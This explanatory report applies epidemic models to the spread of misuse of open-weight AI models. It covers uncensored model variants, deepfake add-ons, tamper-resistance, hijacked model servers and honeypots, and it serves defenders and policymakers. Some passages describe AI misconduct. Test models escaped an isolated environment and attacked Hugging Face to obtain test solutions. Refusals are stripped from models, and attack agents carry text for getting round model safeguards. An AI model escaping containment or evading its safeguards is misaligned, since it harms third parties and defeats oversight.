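Fraser and colleagues used published studies to estimate R0 and θ for four diseases. The last column shows the result of their formula for the highest values in each range.

| Disease | R0 | θ | R under perfect isolation, at the highest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | Below 11% | 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30–50% | 10.5 |
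| HIV | Up to about 5 | Above 80% | 5 |

SARS was the easiest to control. The amount of virus in patients peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, which gave hospitals time to isolate them before they became most infectious. Even at the highest estimates, isolating 90 percent of patients would reduce R to 0.80. The response still had to be thorough, since isolating only 75 percent would leave R at 1.33.

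Isolation alone would control smallpox at the low end of the estimates but not at the high end. Fraser and colleagues found that adding effective contact tracing would control it even at the highest R0. They thought other modellers had been less hopeful largely because those modellers assumed too much hidden spread. The estimate of θ also depends on which symptom prompts isolation. The range in the table counts from the rash, but fever comes first, and patients who stayed at home once it began would infect fewer people. Responders can therefore sometimes lower θ by learning to recognise an earlier sign.

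The case that influenza can't be controlled is weaker than the table suggests. The upper limit of 21 comes from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, and Fraser and colleagues could set no lower limit for a new strain. At an R0 of 2, perfect isolation would bring R to between 0.6 and 1. But the researchers also argued that responders would have almost no time to find patients and their contacts, because people develop influenza about two days after infection and are infectious for three or four days.

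HIV has a modest R0 outside high-risk groups, but people can pass it on for years before they develop AIDS. Waiting for symptoms before responding would have done little to stop its early spread.

Nobody knows these values when a new disease first appears. Fraser and colleagues recommended estimating θ early by tracing who infected whom among the first few hundred cases. The estimate is the proportion of infections whose source had no symptoms at the time.

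### Tracing contacts quickly and completely

Contact tracing can prevent some of the hidden spread, because responders can quarantine contacts before they develop symptoms. In simulations by Fraser and colleagues, tracing cut transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90 percent effective. It made little difference when θ was very low, because isolation was already enough, or when θ was very high, because responders found too few cases whose contacts they could trace.

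Tracing can't fully make up for late detection. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, a systematic review, describes a Dutch model in which distancing had reduced R to 1.2 and 40 percent of the spread happened before symptoms appeared. In the model, immediate testing and tracing lowered R to 0.8, but if test results took three days or more, R stayed above 1 even when responders traced every contact instantly.

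*Critical Thresholds in Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Epidemic Control* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly contacts must be traced to contain COVID-19, using records of 1,187 cases and 86,451 close contacts from a 2022 outbreak in Shenzhen, China. The estimated limit was 26 hours for the Delta variant and 13 hours for the more contagious Omicron. The city's official targets were 17 hours and 11 hours. Meeting them would leave a margin of nine hours for Delta but only two for Omicron, so a delay of a few hours could let an Omicron outbreak grow again.

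Shenzhen also used mass testing, which found the 18.6 percent of cases that tracing had missed. Wang and colleagues simulated tracing without mass testing. The table gives the highest R0 that tracing could contain, depending on how long it took and what proportion of contacts it missed.

| Time to trace contacts | 18.6% missed | 40% missed | 70% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | 3.10 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
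| 24 hours | 2.39 | 1.68 | 1.24 |
| 48 hours | 1.70 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| 72 hours | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.09 |

Faster tracing helps much more when tracers miss few people. Cutting the time from 72 hours to 11 raises the limit from 1.36 to 3.10 in the first column, but only from 1.09 to 1.28 in the last. A health authority that misses most contacts would gain more from finding them than from calling the others sooner. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the limits are probably optimistic for other places because they rest on Shenzhen's data and leave out infections brought in from elsewhere.

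### Doubling time

R0 and θ determine whether isolation can shrink an outbreak. They do not determine how large it will be when the response starts, which also depends on the generation time. Fraser and colleagues give the doubling time of a growing outbreak as roughly

doubling time ≈ ln(2) × Tg ÷ (R0 − 1)

Each case produces R0 new ones and then stops spreading the disease, for a net gain of R0 − 1 cases in about one generation, Tg. The growth rate r is therefore about (R0 − 1)/Tg. At a steady growth rate, the number of cases doubles in ln(2)/r.

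This formula is only a rough guide, though it is exact if people are most infectious immediately after infection and their infectiousness then declines exponentially. If every infection happened exactly one generation time after the one that caused it, the doubling time would be longer, at ln(2) × Tg ÷ ln(R0). In the earlier example, where each case led to two more a week later, the rough formula gives 4.9 days, but the true doubling time is seven days.

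Even so, diseases differ enough for the formula to be useful. Andes virus is a hantavirus that can pass from person to person, and it caused an outbreak on a cruise ship in 2026. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* (Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues, 2026) uses an R0 of 2.12 and estimates an average of 22.8 days between symptoms appearing in one person and in someone they infect. If that interval is taken as the generation time, cases would double every two to three weeks. With the COVID-19 values used by Scarabel and colleagues (an R0 of 2.5 and a generation time of five days), cases would double every two to four days.

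If responders took the full 15 days that 7-1-7 allows and the disease spread freely until then, cases of Andes virus would roughly double at most. Cases of COVID-19 would multiply by at least 16, and by about 90 according to the rough formula.

### Three meanings of "under control"

Control here has so far meant an R below one. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* that governments have used at least three definitions, and that an outbreak may be controllable under one but not another.

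The most demanding goal is elimination, meaning no transmission within a given area. It is the usual aim with Ebola, and Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China pursued it for a time with COVID-19. A government may instead aim only to keep R below one. Britain did this with mpox in 2022 and 2023 because it considered elimination impossible in that period. Or a government may try to keep the harm tolerable, for example by holding severe cases below the number hospitals can treat. Many countries introduced lockdowns for this purpose during COVID-19.

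An outbreak with an R below one can still do a lot of damage before it ends. If R stays constant, each current case leads to R/(1 − R) further cases in total. With 10,000 current cases, that means about 13,000 more if R is 0.57 and 90,000 more if R is 0.9, which could overwhelm hospitals even though the outbreak is shrinking. Conversely, a disease can keep circulating at a tolerable level for years, as COVID-19 does where vaccination has made severe illness rarer.

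The cruise-ship outbreak ended in elimination. TravelHealthPro's *Outbreak Updates* (2026) lists 13 cases, three of them fatal, and no new ones after May 25. Health authorities followed up contacts in 33 countries and overseas territories, and 317 high-risk contacts had completed quarantine by July 2, according to WHO (2026).

Conditions favoured the responders because the virus spreads slowly and the ship had a list of everyone on board. Marziano and colleagues assumed that hidden spread was negligible, so by the formula responders had to isolate 53 percent of cases. The result was similar in their simulations, which began with one infectious person in a general population: if responders isolated more than half of all cases from the start, the outbreak died out within four months more than 90 percent of the time. Isolating half of the cases from the start was also enough to keep an outbreak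 under 50 people with 95 percent probability, but responders had to isolate 80 percent if they began 30 days after the first symptoms.

But over 70 percent of the simulated outbreaks also died out when nobody intervened. Most people with Andes virus infect nobody and a few infect many, so a chain of infections often ends by chance. Thompson and colleagues therefore distinguish an outbreak that fades out from one that responders bring under control. A single outbreak that ended after a response is weak evidence that the response worked.

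Thompson and colleagues also discuss factors that R0 and θ leave out. Mild symptoms, or symptoms that resemble those of other diseases, make cases harder to find. People may refuse to isolate or be unable to afford it. The pathogen can evolve to spread more easily or escape immunity, so measures that were once sufficient may stop working. Hospital admissions lag behind infections, so a government that waits until its wards are nearly full acts too late.

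Capacity also matters, because each case takes work to isolate and trace. Scarabel and colleagues simulated an epidemic that contact tracing was controlling, then paused the tracing. After a 30-day pause, tracing regained control. After 50 days, there were more cases than the tracers could handle, and the epidemic kept growing even after tracing resumed. Measures that apply to everyone, such as wearing masks, depend less on the number of cases, but they burden the whole population.

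### Blocking a computer worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines through a weakness in their software, without anyone having to open a file. On July 19, 2001, a worm called Code-Red v2 began spreading through Microsoft web servers. It infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours, peaking at 2,000 a minute. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) asked how quickly an automatic defence would have to react to contain such a worm.

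They used one of the simplest epidemic models, in which every machine is either susceptible or infected. An infected machine contacts internet addresses at random and infects any vulnerable machine it reaches. If i is the infected proportion of vulnerable machines, it grows as

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

The contact rate β is the number of addresses an infected machine tries per second, multiplied by the share of all addresses belonging to vulnerable machines. Code-Red tried about ten addresses a second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, an infected machine would find a victim about every 20 minutes at first, and the number of infected machines would double about every 14 minutes.

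Moore and colleagues compared two defences. One blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. The other blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. Reaction time runs from infection until the block takes effect, so it includes detection, warning and response. They counted a defence as fully effective if, with 95 percent certainty, it limited the worm to 1 percent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. They used this strict standard because a worm can spread much faster than average if it happens to find several victims early.

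Blocking infected machines worked only if defenders reacted in under 20 minutes. A machine that finds a victim every 20 minutes infects fewer than one other on average if defenders block it sooner than that, which meets the control condition of R below one. If they take longer, each machine infects more than one other before they block it, and the worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine.

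Defenders had two hours to respond if they blocked the worm's content. Blocking infected machines instead means identifying each new one, and defenders fall behind as the numbers grow. Once they can recognise the worm's code, a single update protects everyone against all its copies. The worm spreads freely until the update arrives and then stops. One infected machine leads to about 400 on average in two hours, still a tiny part of the vulnerable population, and to more than 8,000 in three hours.

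Accepting more infections gives defenders little extra time. If they let the worm reach 10 percent of machines instead of 1 percent, the time they have to react rises only to 25 minutes for blocking machines and three hours for blocking content, according to slides from CAIDA, an internet research group. Faster worms shorten these times proportionally. At 100 attempts a second, defenders must react within three minutes by blocking machines, or 18 by blocking content, to keep the worm to 10 percent. At 1,000 attempts a second, they have only about two minutes even if they block content, which is too little time for people to make the decision.

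The advantage of blocking content shrinks if the worm rewrites its code as it spreads, because one description no longer fits all copies. In the extreme case, defenders need a new description for every infected machine, and the 20-minute limit applies again.

### How widely the defence is deployed

These figures assume that every uninfected machine uses the defence. Moore and colleagues then placed the vulnerable machines on a map of the internet from July 2001 and gave the defence to only some networks. They kept the reaction time at two hours, which had been enough to contain Code-Red when every uninfected machine used the defence.

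When three quarters of customer networks blocked the worm's content at their borders, it still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Blocking worked much better at large internet service providers, because they also carry other networks' traffic. The ten largest could intercept almost 90 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines, and when the 40 largest took part, infections stayed below 5 percent.

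The 100 largest providers covered about 99 percent of the paths between machines, but their blocking could not contain a fast worm. However quickly they reacted, a worm making 100 attempts a second could still infect 18 percent of vulnerable machines. If one attempt in a hundred gets through, the number of infected machines still doubles roughly every two hours.

An infected machine also keeps trying to infect others until someone repairs it, so any gap lets the worm reach more machines each day. Moore and colleagues stopped their simulations after 24 hours because they thought specialists would need at least that long to develop and distribute a repair. During the real Code-Red outbreak, it took 16 days for most owners to fix the weakness, and thousands of machines were still vulnerable after six weeks.

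## How misuse grows after weights are released

Unlike a computer worm, which copies itself, an open model spreads only when a person copies it, alters it or shows someone else how to use it. Applying the conditions for control to misuse therefore requires first deciding what counts as the infection. It could be the copies of the weights, the altered versions and ready-made tools that people build from them, or the know-how that offenders pass to one another. These spread by different routes, and responders have a much better chance against some than others.

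### Contagion and common source

Misuse can spread in either of two ways that epidemiologists distinguish in disease outbreaks. It can pass from person to person, or it can reach many people from one source, as illness does from a contaminated well.

In the contagion model, a case is an offender, and offenders cause new cases by recruiting or equipping others. A pupil who makes fake nude images of a classmate and shows two friends how to do it has caused two cases. The condition for SARS and smallpox then applies, so stopping known offenders ends the outbreak only if the hidden share θ is below 1/R0. Here, θ is the share of recruiting and teaching that happens before anyone can recognise what the offenders are doing, or in private groups that nobody else sees.

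In the common-source model, people draw independently on one supply. Each person reads about an AI model, downloads it and misuses it without being recruited, so arresting one has no effect on the next. Nobody can shut off access to published weights the way health officials can close a contaminated well.

Quick response still helps in the common-source model. Suppose ten people a week independently start misusing an AI model, and each causes one incident a week until the police stop them. If the police take 20 weeks to stop each person, about 200 offenders are active at any time, causing about 200 incidents a week. If they take two weeks, there are only about 20 incidents a week. The faster response cuts the harm by 90 percent, but the police must keep stopping ten new offenders every week for as long as the model is available and people want to misuse it.

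Real misuse is probably a mixture. Let *a* be the number of people who start independently in each generation, and R the average number that each offender brings in. Once the numbers have settled, the new offenders per generation, *n*, satisfy n = a + Rn, which gives

n = a/(1 − R)

as long as R is below one. If *a* is 10 and R is 0.9, there are 100 new offenders per generation. Lowering R to 0.5 reduces this to 20, but even stopping all recruitment leaves 10. Breaking up networks of offenders therefore removes most of the misuse if R is close to one and very little if it is close to zero. If R is above one, the number keeps growing until responders lower R or offenders run out of people to recruit.

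### Copies and altered versions

The weights themselves act like a common source, since many people can download the same files. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, together had about 5 million downloads a month in early 2025. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of offenders, because one person or server can download the same file many times and most counts don't distinguish lawful from unlawful use.

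Altered versions are closer to misuse. Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but other people publish "uncensored" versions that refuse much less often. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored versions on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 smaller copies, most suited to ordinary computers.

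More than a thousand accounts produced the originals, and 61 percent of those accounts published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the copies. Acting against those three would affect more of the supply than acting against hundreds of producers, but it would not retrieve what people had already downloaded. One of the three accounts later disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that other copies are still circulating.

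Ready-made tools can suddenly increase the number of modified models being published. Before November 2025, removing a model's refusals required some technical knowledge, and producers published about 89 originals a month. Then a programmer released a tool that automated the work, and over the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month. The tool accounts for only a little over half of the later output, so models made with other or unstated methods also became more common.

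*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition, any language model without proper safeguards, and found 11,598 on Hugging Face. People added 42 such models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. If growth continued at a steady rate over those 23 months, the monthly number doubled about every 5.3 months. A third of the models had also spread to at least one of five other hosting sites.

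In tests on a sample, the uncensored models answered 69 percent of harmful requests, while ordinary models answered 23 percent. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examines 8,608 repositories of altered models. Three separate searches have now found thousands of these models.

Adding up the downloads would greatly exaggerate the demand for models with their safeguards removed. Three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found are compressed copies of others. Their list also includes models that never had safeguards, such as the most downloaded one, Mistral-7B-v0.1, with about 20 million downloads.

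Part of the rise in altered models reflects the growth of Hugging Face as a whole. The site had about 700,000 models in June 2024, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 2 million.

The number of altered models is also a poor guide to how many people build things with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend an uncensored model. An AI classifier labeled a quarter of them explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, though nobody checked the labels by hand. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth began to accelerate months before the new tool appeared, after another service had made altered models easy to install. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

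### Downloadable deepfake models

Image generators can be altered with a small add-on file that makes them produce a likeness of a particular person. On Civitai, a site for sharing such files, Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 tagged "celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 deepfake models that the researchers studied more closely, 96 percent depicted women.

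Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, a new open image model, and reached almost 2,400 in December alone. By the end of the year, 29 percent of the Flux variants in the study were deepfake models. The August jump suggests that many people responded to the same release at once, since spread from person to person would normally produce a more gradual rise. However, a gradual rise does not prove person-to-person spread, because growing publicity or a growing website can produce the same curve.

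Here too, a few people uploaded a large share of the celebrity models. One user uploaded 975, while half of the 2,804 uploaders contributed only one each.

According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), after Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users archived more than 5,000 of the banned files and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Some stayed available there for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) traced the sexual image and video models that users of the forum 4chan recommended to one another, and found that almost all the links led to a single archive. Other sites had deleted 63 percent of that archive's models at least once, yet anyone could still download them.

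Deletion still helps because it makes a file harder to find. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it a significant barrier for many casual users but not for motivated ones. In the formula above, deletion can lower *a*, the number of people who start independently, without bringing it to zero.

### How soon altered versions appear

The first altered version of a model can appear very soon after its release. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026, and within days someone published a version with its refusals removed, according to the company blog Engenious. One case is weak evidence of a typical delay, but people have also modified image models quickly. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and a technique for training it to reproduce a particular person's appearance followed in September. Kamachee and colleagues report that communities dedicated to non-consensual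 images formed within months.

A monitoring programme can't count on a long quiet period after release in which to prepare. Although the publication of an altered version is not yet an incident, it can be an early warning because it is public and dated, while the first harmful use may happen on a private computer.

### How offenders teach one another

The best evidence of contagion comes from the 4chan study. Cui and colleagues followed a board for 41 days in early 2026, where some users ask for fake sexual images of real people and others produce them. They used automated detectors to identify 24,105 fake images and videos and 16,876 requests. Three quarters of the requests concerned people who were not celebrities, and producers fulfilled at least 23 percent of all requests.

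Most users post anonymously, so the researchers focused on 61 active producers who used a name and had posted at least five items. They made a fifth of the material, and the most prolific made 780 items. Of the 61 producers, 17 also gave others practical advice on making such images. Requests peaked when the most prolific producer opened new threads, and producers started the five threads with the most requests.

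These people may therefore spread misuse both by training new producers and by encouraging others to make requests. Cui and colleagues conclude that active producers drive demand. The data fit that conclusion, but some of the requests might have gone to other threads if those producers had not been there. Stopping all 61 would have prevented only a fifth of the material, unless they also made some of the anonymous posts or taught the people who did.

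Similar teaching happens on criminal forums. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that mentioned uncensored language models. Most advertised finished applications, but in the rest, experienced users explained how to build a substitute for the commercial applications.

None of this gives a value for R, because nobody knows how many pupils went on to offend. Investigators could estimate R by asking the first few hundred known offenders how they learned, much as Fraser and colleagues proposed for diseases. If the number of offenders is steady, the share who learned from another offender equals R, by the formula n = a + Rn. If 40 out of 100 learned this way, R is about 0.4, and breaking every link between offenders would prevent 40 percent of cases. If the number is rising, R is higher than this share, because current offenders learned from a smaller previous generation.

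Such an estimate would miss the effect of published guides. Advice in a private conversation reaches one person, but thousands can read a published guide without further contact with the offender who wrote it. The 4chan users linked to two such guides, one of them a general tutorial that does not mention sexual images. Know-how that began as contagion thus becomes another common source, and arresting the author does not remove it.

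Investigators can trace the models themselves more easily. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, much as virologists compare genomes to find out how a virus spread. The tree shows which model each one was made from, but not who used it or who taught those users.

### Can developers make safeguards last?

Misuse would grow more slowly if altering a model were difficult. Developers can train a finished model so that its refusals, or deliberate gaps in its knowledge, survive further training by someone else. They can also remove material on dangerous topics from the training data so that the model never learns it.

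Defences added to finished models have been disappointing. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that these defences withstand hostile training on thousands of examples, while outside testers have overcome the best of them within several hundred training steps. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 100 training examples can restore knowledge a model was deliberately made to forget.

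Claims and outside tests differ partly because researchers choose different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight language models. Few developers test for tampering. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile training before release.

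The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes an experiment with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering the training data was more than ten times as effective against hostile training as defences added later. The filtering caused no significant loss of general performance. Casper and colleagues add that it took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, but also discarded many harmless documents.

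Filtering training data seems to work when developers remove a whole scientific field, and to work less well against simple tendencies such as offensive language. It was ineffective in one attempt with gpt-oss. Nobody has settled whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model can also answer questions about a subject missing from its training data if the user supplies a textbook.

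Stability AI trained version 1 of Stable Diffusion on largely unfiltered images from the web, then removed adult content from the training data for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 on Civitai and 186 of version 2. They also found 19,015 of SDXL, a later model that Stability AI appears to have trained without the strict filter.

Sexual variants were 200 times scarcer for version 2, which was filtered, than for version 1. But the ratios of sexual to other variants in the same study imply that the others were also about 80 times scarcer, because people did not use version 2 much. Some users wrote that they had given it up because of the filter, so the filter may have caused part of this general decline too. The comparison supports filtering but can't show how large its effect was.

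A developer's report that it filtered its training data does not guarantee that the model won't be misused, either. Alibaba reported screening all the training data for its open video model, Wan, for inappropriate content, but Cui and colleagues attributed two thirds of the videos in their study to Wan.

The common-source model also explains why moderate resistance to tampering achieves so little. According to Casper and colleagues, overcoming even a strong defence may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If it costs $50 and 5,000 people download the result, the cost is one cent per user, and only one of them needs any skill. A defence must therefore stop the most capable person willing to publish an altered version, rather than the average offender.

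For dangerous science, filtering has a better chance of meeting this standard, because someone would have to find and organise the missing material before teaching it to the model. It is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

### How many incidents occur during the lag

Whichever way misuse spreads, its growth rate determines what a delay costs. Let *i* be the number of incidents per week at the start, *r* the growth rate per week and L the total lag in weeks. If growth is steady, the rate after *t* weeks is i × e^(rt). Adding up the incidents over the whole lag gives

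N = ∫₀ᴸ i e^(rt) dt = (i/r)(e^(rL) − 1)

Suppose misuse starts at one incident a week and doubles every four weeks. Then r = ln(2)/4, or about 0.173. A lag of eight weeks contains two doublings, so e^(rL) is 4 and N = (1/0.173) × 3, or about 17 incidents. A lag of 26 weeks contains six and a half doublings, so e^(rL) is about 90.5 and N is about 517.

| Total lag | No growth | Doubling every 13 weeks | Doubling every 4 weeks |
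|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 weeks | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| 16 weeks | 16 | 25 | 87 |
| 26 weeks | 26 | 56 | 517 |

When misuse grows rapidly, most of the harm comes at the end of the lag. Responding in 22 weeks instead of 26 cuts the number of incidents by about half, from 517 to 255. Halving the starting rate would have the same effect. Without growth, finishing four weeks sooner would prevent only four incidents.

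The formula holds for both models of misuse, but *r* means something different in each. In the contagion model, *r* follows from the reproduction number, R, and the generation time, and responders can make it negative by bringing R below one. In the common-source model, *r* reflects how quickly interest, publicity and ease of use are growing. Stopping known offenders then lowers the number of incidents for a while but does not change the rate at which new offenders arrive.

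The four-week doubling time is an assumption chosen for illustration. If misuse grew only as fast as the number of uncensored models in Lin and colleagues' data, it would double about every 23 weeks, and a 26-week lag would result in roughly 40 incidents. There is no good reason to expect misuse to grow in step with the number of models, because one popular model can attract many offenders while hundreds of others may attract none.

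The assumption of steady growth can fail in either direction. The tool of November 2025 raised the output of altered models almost fourfold within months. If incidents ran at one a week and jumped to 3.8 a week halfway through a 26-week lag, the total would be about 62 instead of 26, and nobody could have predicted the jump from the first 13 weeks of data. Growth must also slow eventually, as it did for the Code-Red worm when it ran out of vulnerable machines. If only 50 people want to commit some offence, the number who commit it can't keep doubling for long.

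### Offenders are not pathogens

Offenders, unlike viruses, can deliberately undo a countermeasure, as users did when they re-uploaded models that Civitai had banned. The 4chan users also posted invitations to private Discord and Telegram groups. If offenders moved to those groups, the hidden share, θ, would rise, so an estimate made before a crackdown may be too low afterwards.

Offenders can also switch to a different source. Cui and colleagues note that users of Grok, a hosted model from the company xAI, produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. That is more than a hundred times as many as the researchers found on the 4chan board in 41 days, though the two counts use different definitions. Misuse can therefore grow quickly without open weights, but xAI can shut off this source.

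For some kinds of misuse, there may be too few offenders for averages to be useful. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that evidence of how people use altered language models is largely anecdotal. One example is a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. The claim may be false, and a reproduction number estimated from a handful of such people would be almost useless. If only five people in a country are seriously planning an attack, stopping one of them matters a great deal, even if none of them would recruit anyone else.

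## How misuse of a downloaded model is noticed

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that something had broken into its systems over a weekend. Its monitoring software had connected several suspicious signals, and a log of more than 17,000 events showed that an autonomous AI agent was running the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company still did not know which model powered the agent, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one.

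Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the models as its own. During a test of their hacking ability, the models had broken out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. This was an accident rather than misuse, and the models were not open-weight. OpenAI could identify them because it ran them on its own computers, where its security team had also noticed unusual activity. If an attacker had run a downloaded model on a private machine, no developer could have identified it.

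Noticing harm, recognizing that someone used AI to cause it, and identifying the model are separate discoveries. Hugging Face made the first two without help, but learned which models were responsible only because the models' developer came forward.

### The odds of missing every incident

Let p be the probability that someone correctly recognises any given incident, and m the average number of incidents up to and including the first one recognised. There is always at least one incident. With probability 1 − p nobody recognises it, and the wait starts again. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives

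m = 1/p

The probability that n incidents all pass unseen is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose people notice the harm in half of all incidents. In a fifth of those, they realise that the offender used AI, and in a fifth of the incidents they know involved AI, they identify the model. They would then recognise the use of AI in 10 percent of all incidents and identify the model in 2 percent.

| What someone recognises | p | Average incidents until first recognition | Chance that 50 incidents all pass unseen | Incidents needed for a 95% chance of at least one recognition |
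|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm | 50% | 2 | Almost zero | 5 |
| The use of AI | 10% | 10 | 0.5% | 29 |
| The model | 2% | 50 | 36% | 149 |

If each incident has a 2 percent chance of revealing which model was used, it will take an average of 50 incidents to identify the model, but in more than a third of cases nobody will have identified it by then.

Better detection saves less time when misuse is growing. Raising p from 2 to 4 percent halves the average number of incidents until recognition, from 50 to 25. If misuse starts at one incident a week and doubles every four weeks, the twenty-fifth incident comes after about ten weeks and the fiftieth after about 13, so doubling the chance of detection saves only about three weeks. Without growth, it would save 25 weeks.

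The formula assumes that incidents are independent and equally easy to recognise. Suppose instead that half of all campaigns leave traces that investigators recognise in 4 percent of incidents, and the other half leave none. The average p is still 2 percent, but after 149 incidents in one campaign, the chance that investigators have recognised none of them is just over 50 percent rather than 5 percent.

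Combining different sources of evidence raises p. If 2, 3 and 5 percent of incidents can be recognised from three independent sources, the chance of recognising a given incident from at least one of them is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 10 percent. All these percentages are invented for illustration. Measuring the real ones would require an estimate of how many incidents nobody noticed.

### Model-sharing sites

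The earliest evidence can appear before anyone has done harm. When someone publishes an altered model on a sharing site, visitors can see its name, description and download count, and often sample images and the model it came from. Researchers have used these details to find models made for sexual images of real people, as Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, explain. (The abbreviations stand for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.)

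Model-sharing sites show which models are available, but not how people misuse them. Uploaders write the descriptions and can falsify them, and the evidence disappears when models move to private forums or messaging channels. Some developers ask for contact details and agreement to terms of use before a download. This records who obtained the file, but not what they did with it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that altered copies often reappear on sharing sites without the original restrictions.

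A site could examine the files instead of relying on their descriptions. Mai and colleagues describe a method that feeds random noise through an image model with an add-on file attached, then classifies the model's internal activity. It can identify add-ons specialised for child sexual abuse material without producing an image. Such methods recognise categories of content, but researchers have not yet shown that these methods can recognise a particular victim.

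### Hijacked and rented servers

Large models need expensive hardware, and some offenders use other people's. Ollama, a popular program for running open models, has no password, but by default it accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a joint search with the scanning company Censys found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

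A scan from outside shows which models a server offers and sometimes the standing instructions its owner has given them. At least 201 of the servers had instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards. The scans could not show what anyone asked the models to do. The researchers also could not classify 16 or 19 percent of the infrastructure, depending on the method, and this makes it harder to find someone to notify.

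Security firms learn much more from a honeypot, a decoy that looks like an unprotected model server and records every request. These servers keep no memory between requests, so an attack program must send its full instructions, tool list and conversation history with each one. Zenity Labs detected three operators this way between March and May 2026. One had aimed an automated attack program at a live French auction site, and Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. Another had connected 150 hacking tools but named no target.

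These requests can also name the model. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the security company Sysdig began watching an operator develop an attack tool on an exposed Ollama server. ("LLMjacking" is the industry's word for using someone else's language model without permission.) The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four were open-weight, including a version of Llama 3.3 with its refusals removed. The names show which models the operator wanted, but a different model may have answered. All the targets were private practice systems, so the tool may have been intended for lawful testing, although using the server was unlawful.

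Sysdig published its findings five days after the first session. Other warnings take longer. The security company Symantec captured an attack agent's full instructions on a decoy in the summer of 2026, and the press report *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) described the case in late October. The agent was supposed to find new targets, steal passwords and install software that generates cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Its instructions included text for getting round a commercial model's safeguards, so they do not show that the agent used an open model.

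Large totals from honeypots are easy to misread. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, but most came from people or programs looking for servers, trying stolen access keys or searching for exposed settings. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports that the security firm GreyNoise logged 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, and Techzine reports another 35,000 sessions from a campaign whose organisers resold access to models at a discount. These figures show strong demand for free and anonymous access, but not how many people went on to attack anyone.

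A decoy also detects only those who connect to it. If 20 of 175,000 exposed servers are decoys, a program that tries every server will find all 20, but an offender who picks ten at random has only about a 0.1 percent chance of picking a decoy. The owner of a real exposed server will rarely notice the offender either. As Clark points out, such owners are usually not watching, and if they looked, they would see a busy machine rather than an attack.

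If a model runs on a rented server, investigators can ask the hosting company about the customer, and specialised hosting platforms can also identify the model. The hosting company can disconnect the customer, which is rarely possible when the model runs on a computer with a home connection.

### Malware and attack logs

After an intrusion, investigators can see what the attacker did on the victim's machines, but not the prompts behind it. They may suspect AI from the speed and number of actions. Reworr and Volkov (2024) tested for it more directly in *LLM Agent Honeypot* by setting up a decoy that invited remote logins. They planted text on it that a language model might obey and a person would ignore, and measured how quickly the visitor responded. Over about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and found eight potential AI agents.

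The result is nearly two years old and is weak evidence of how common such agents are today. It also can't be used to calculate p, because nobody knows how many agents ignored the planted text. But it shows why rare events are hard to detect reliably. If a test wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary attempts, it would have raised about 8,130 false alarms alongside those eight.

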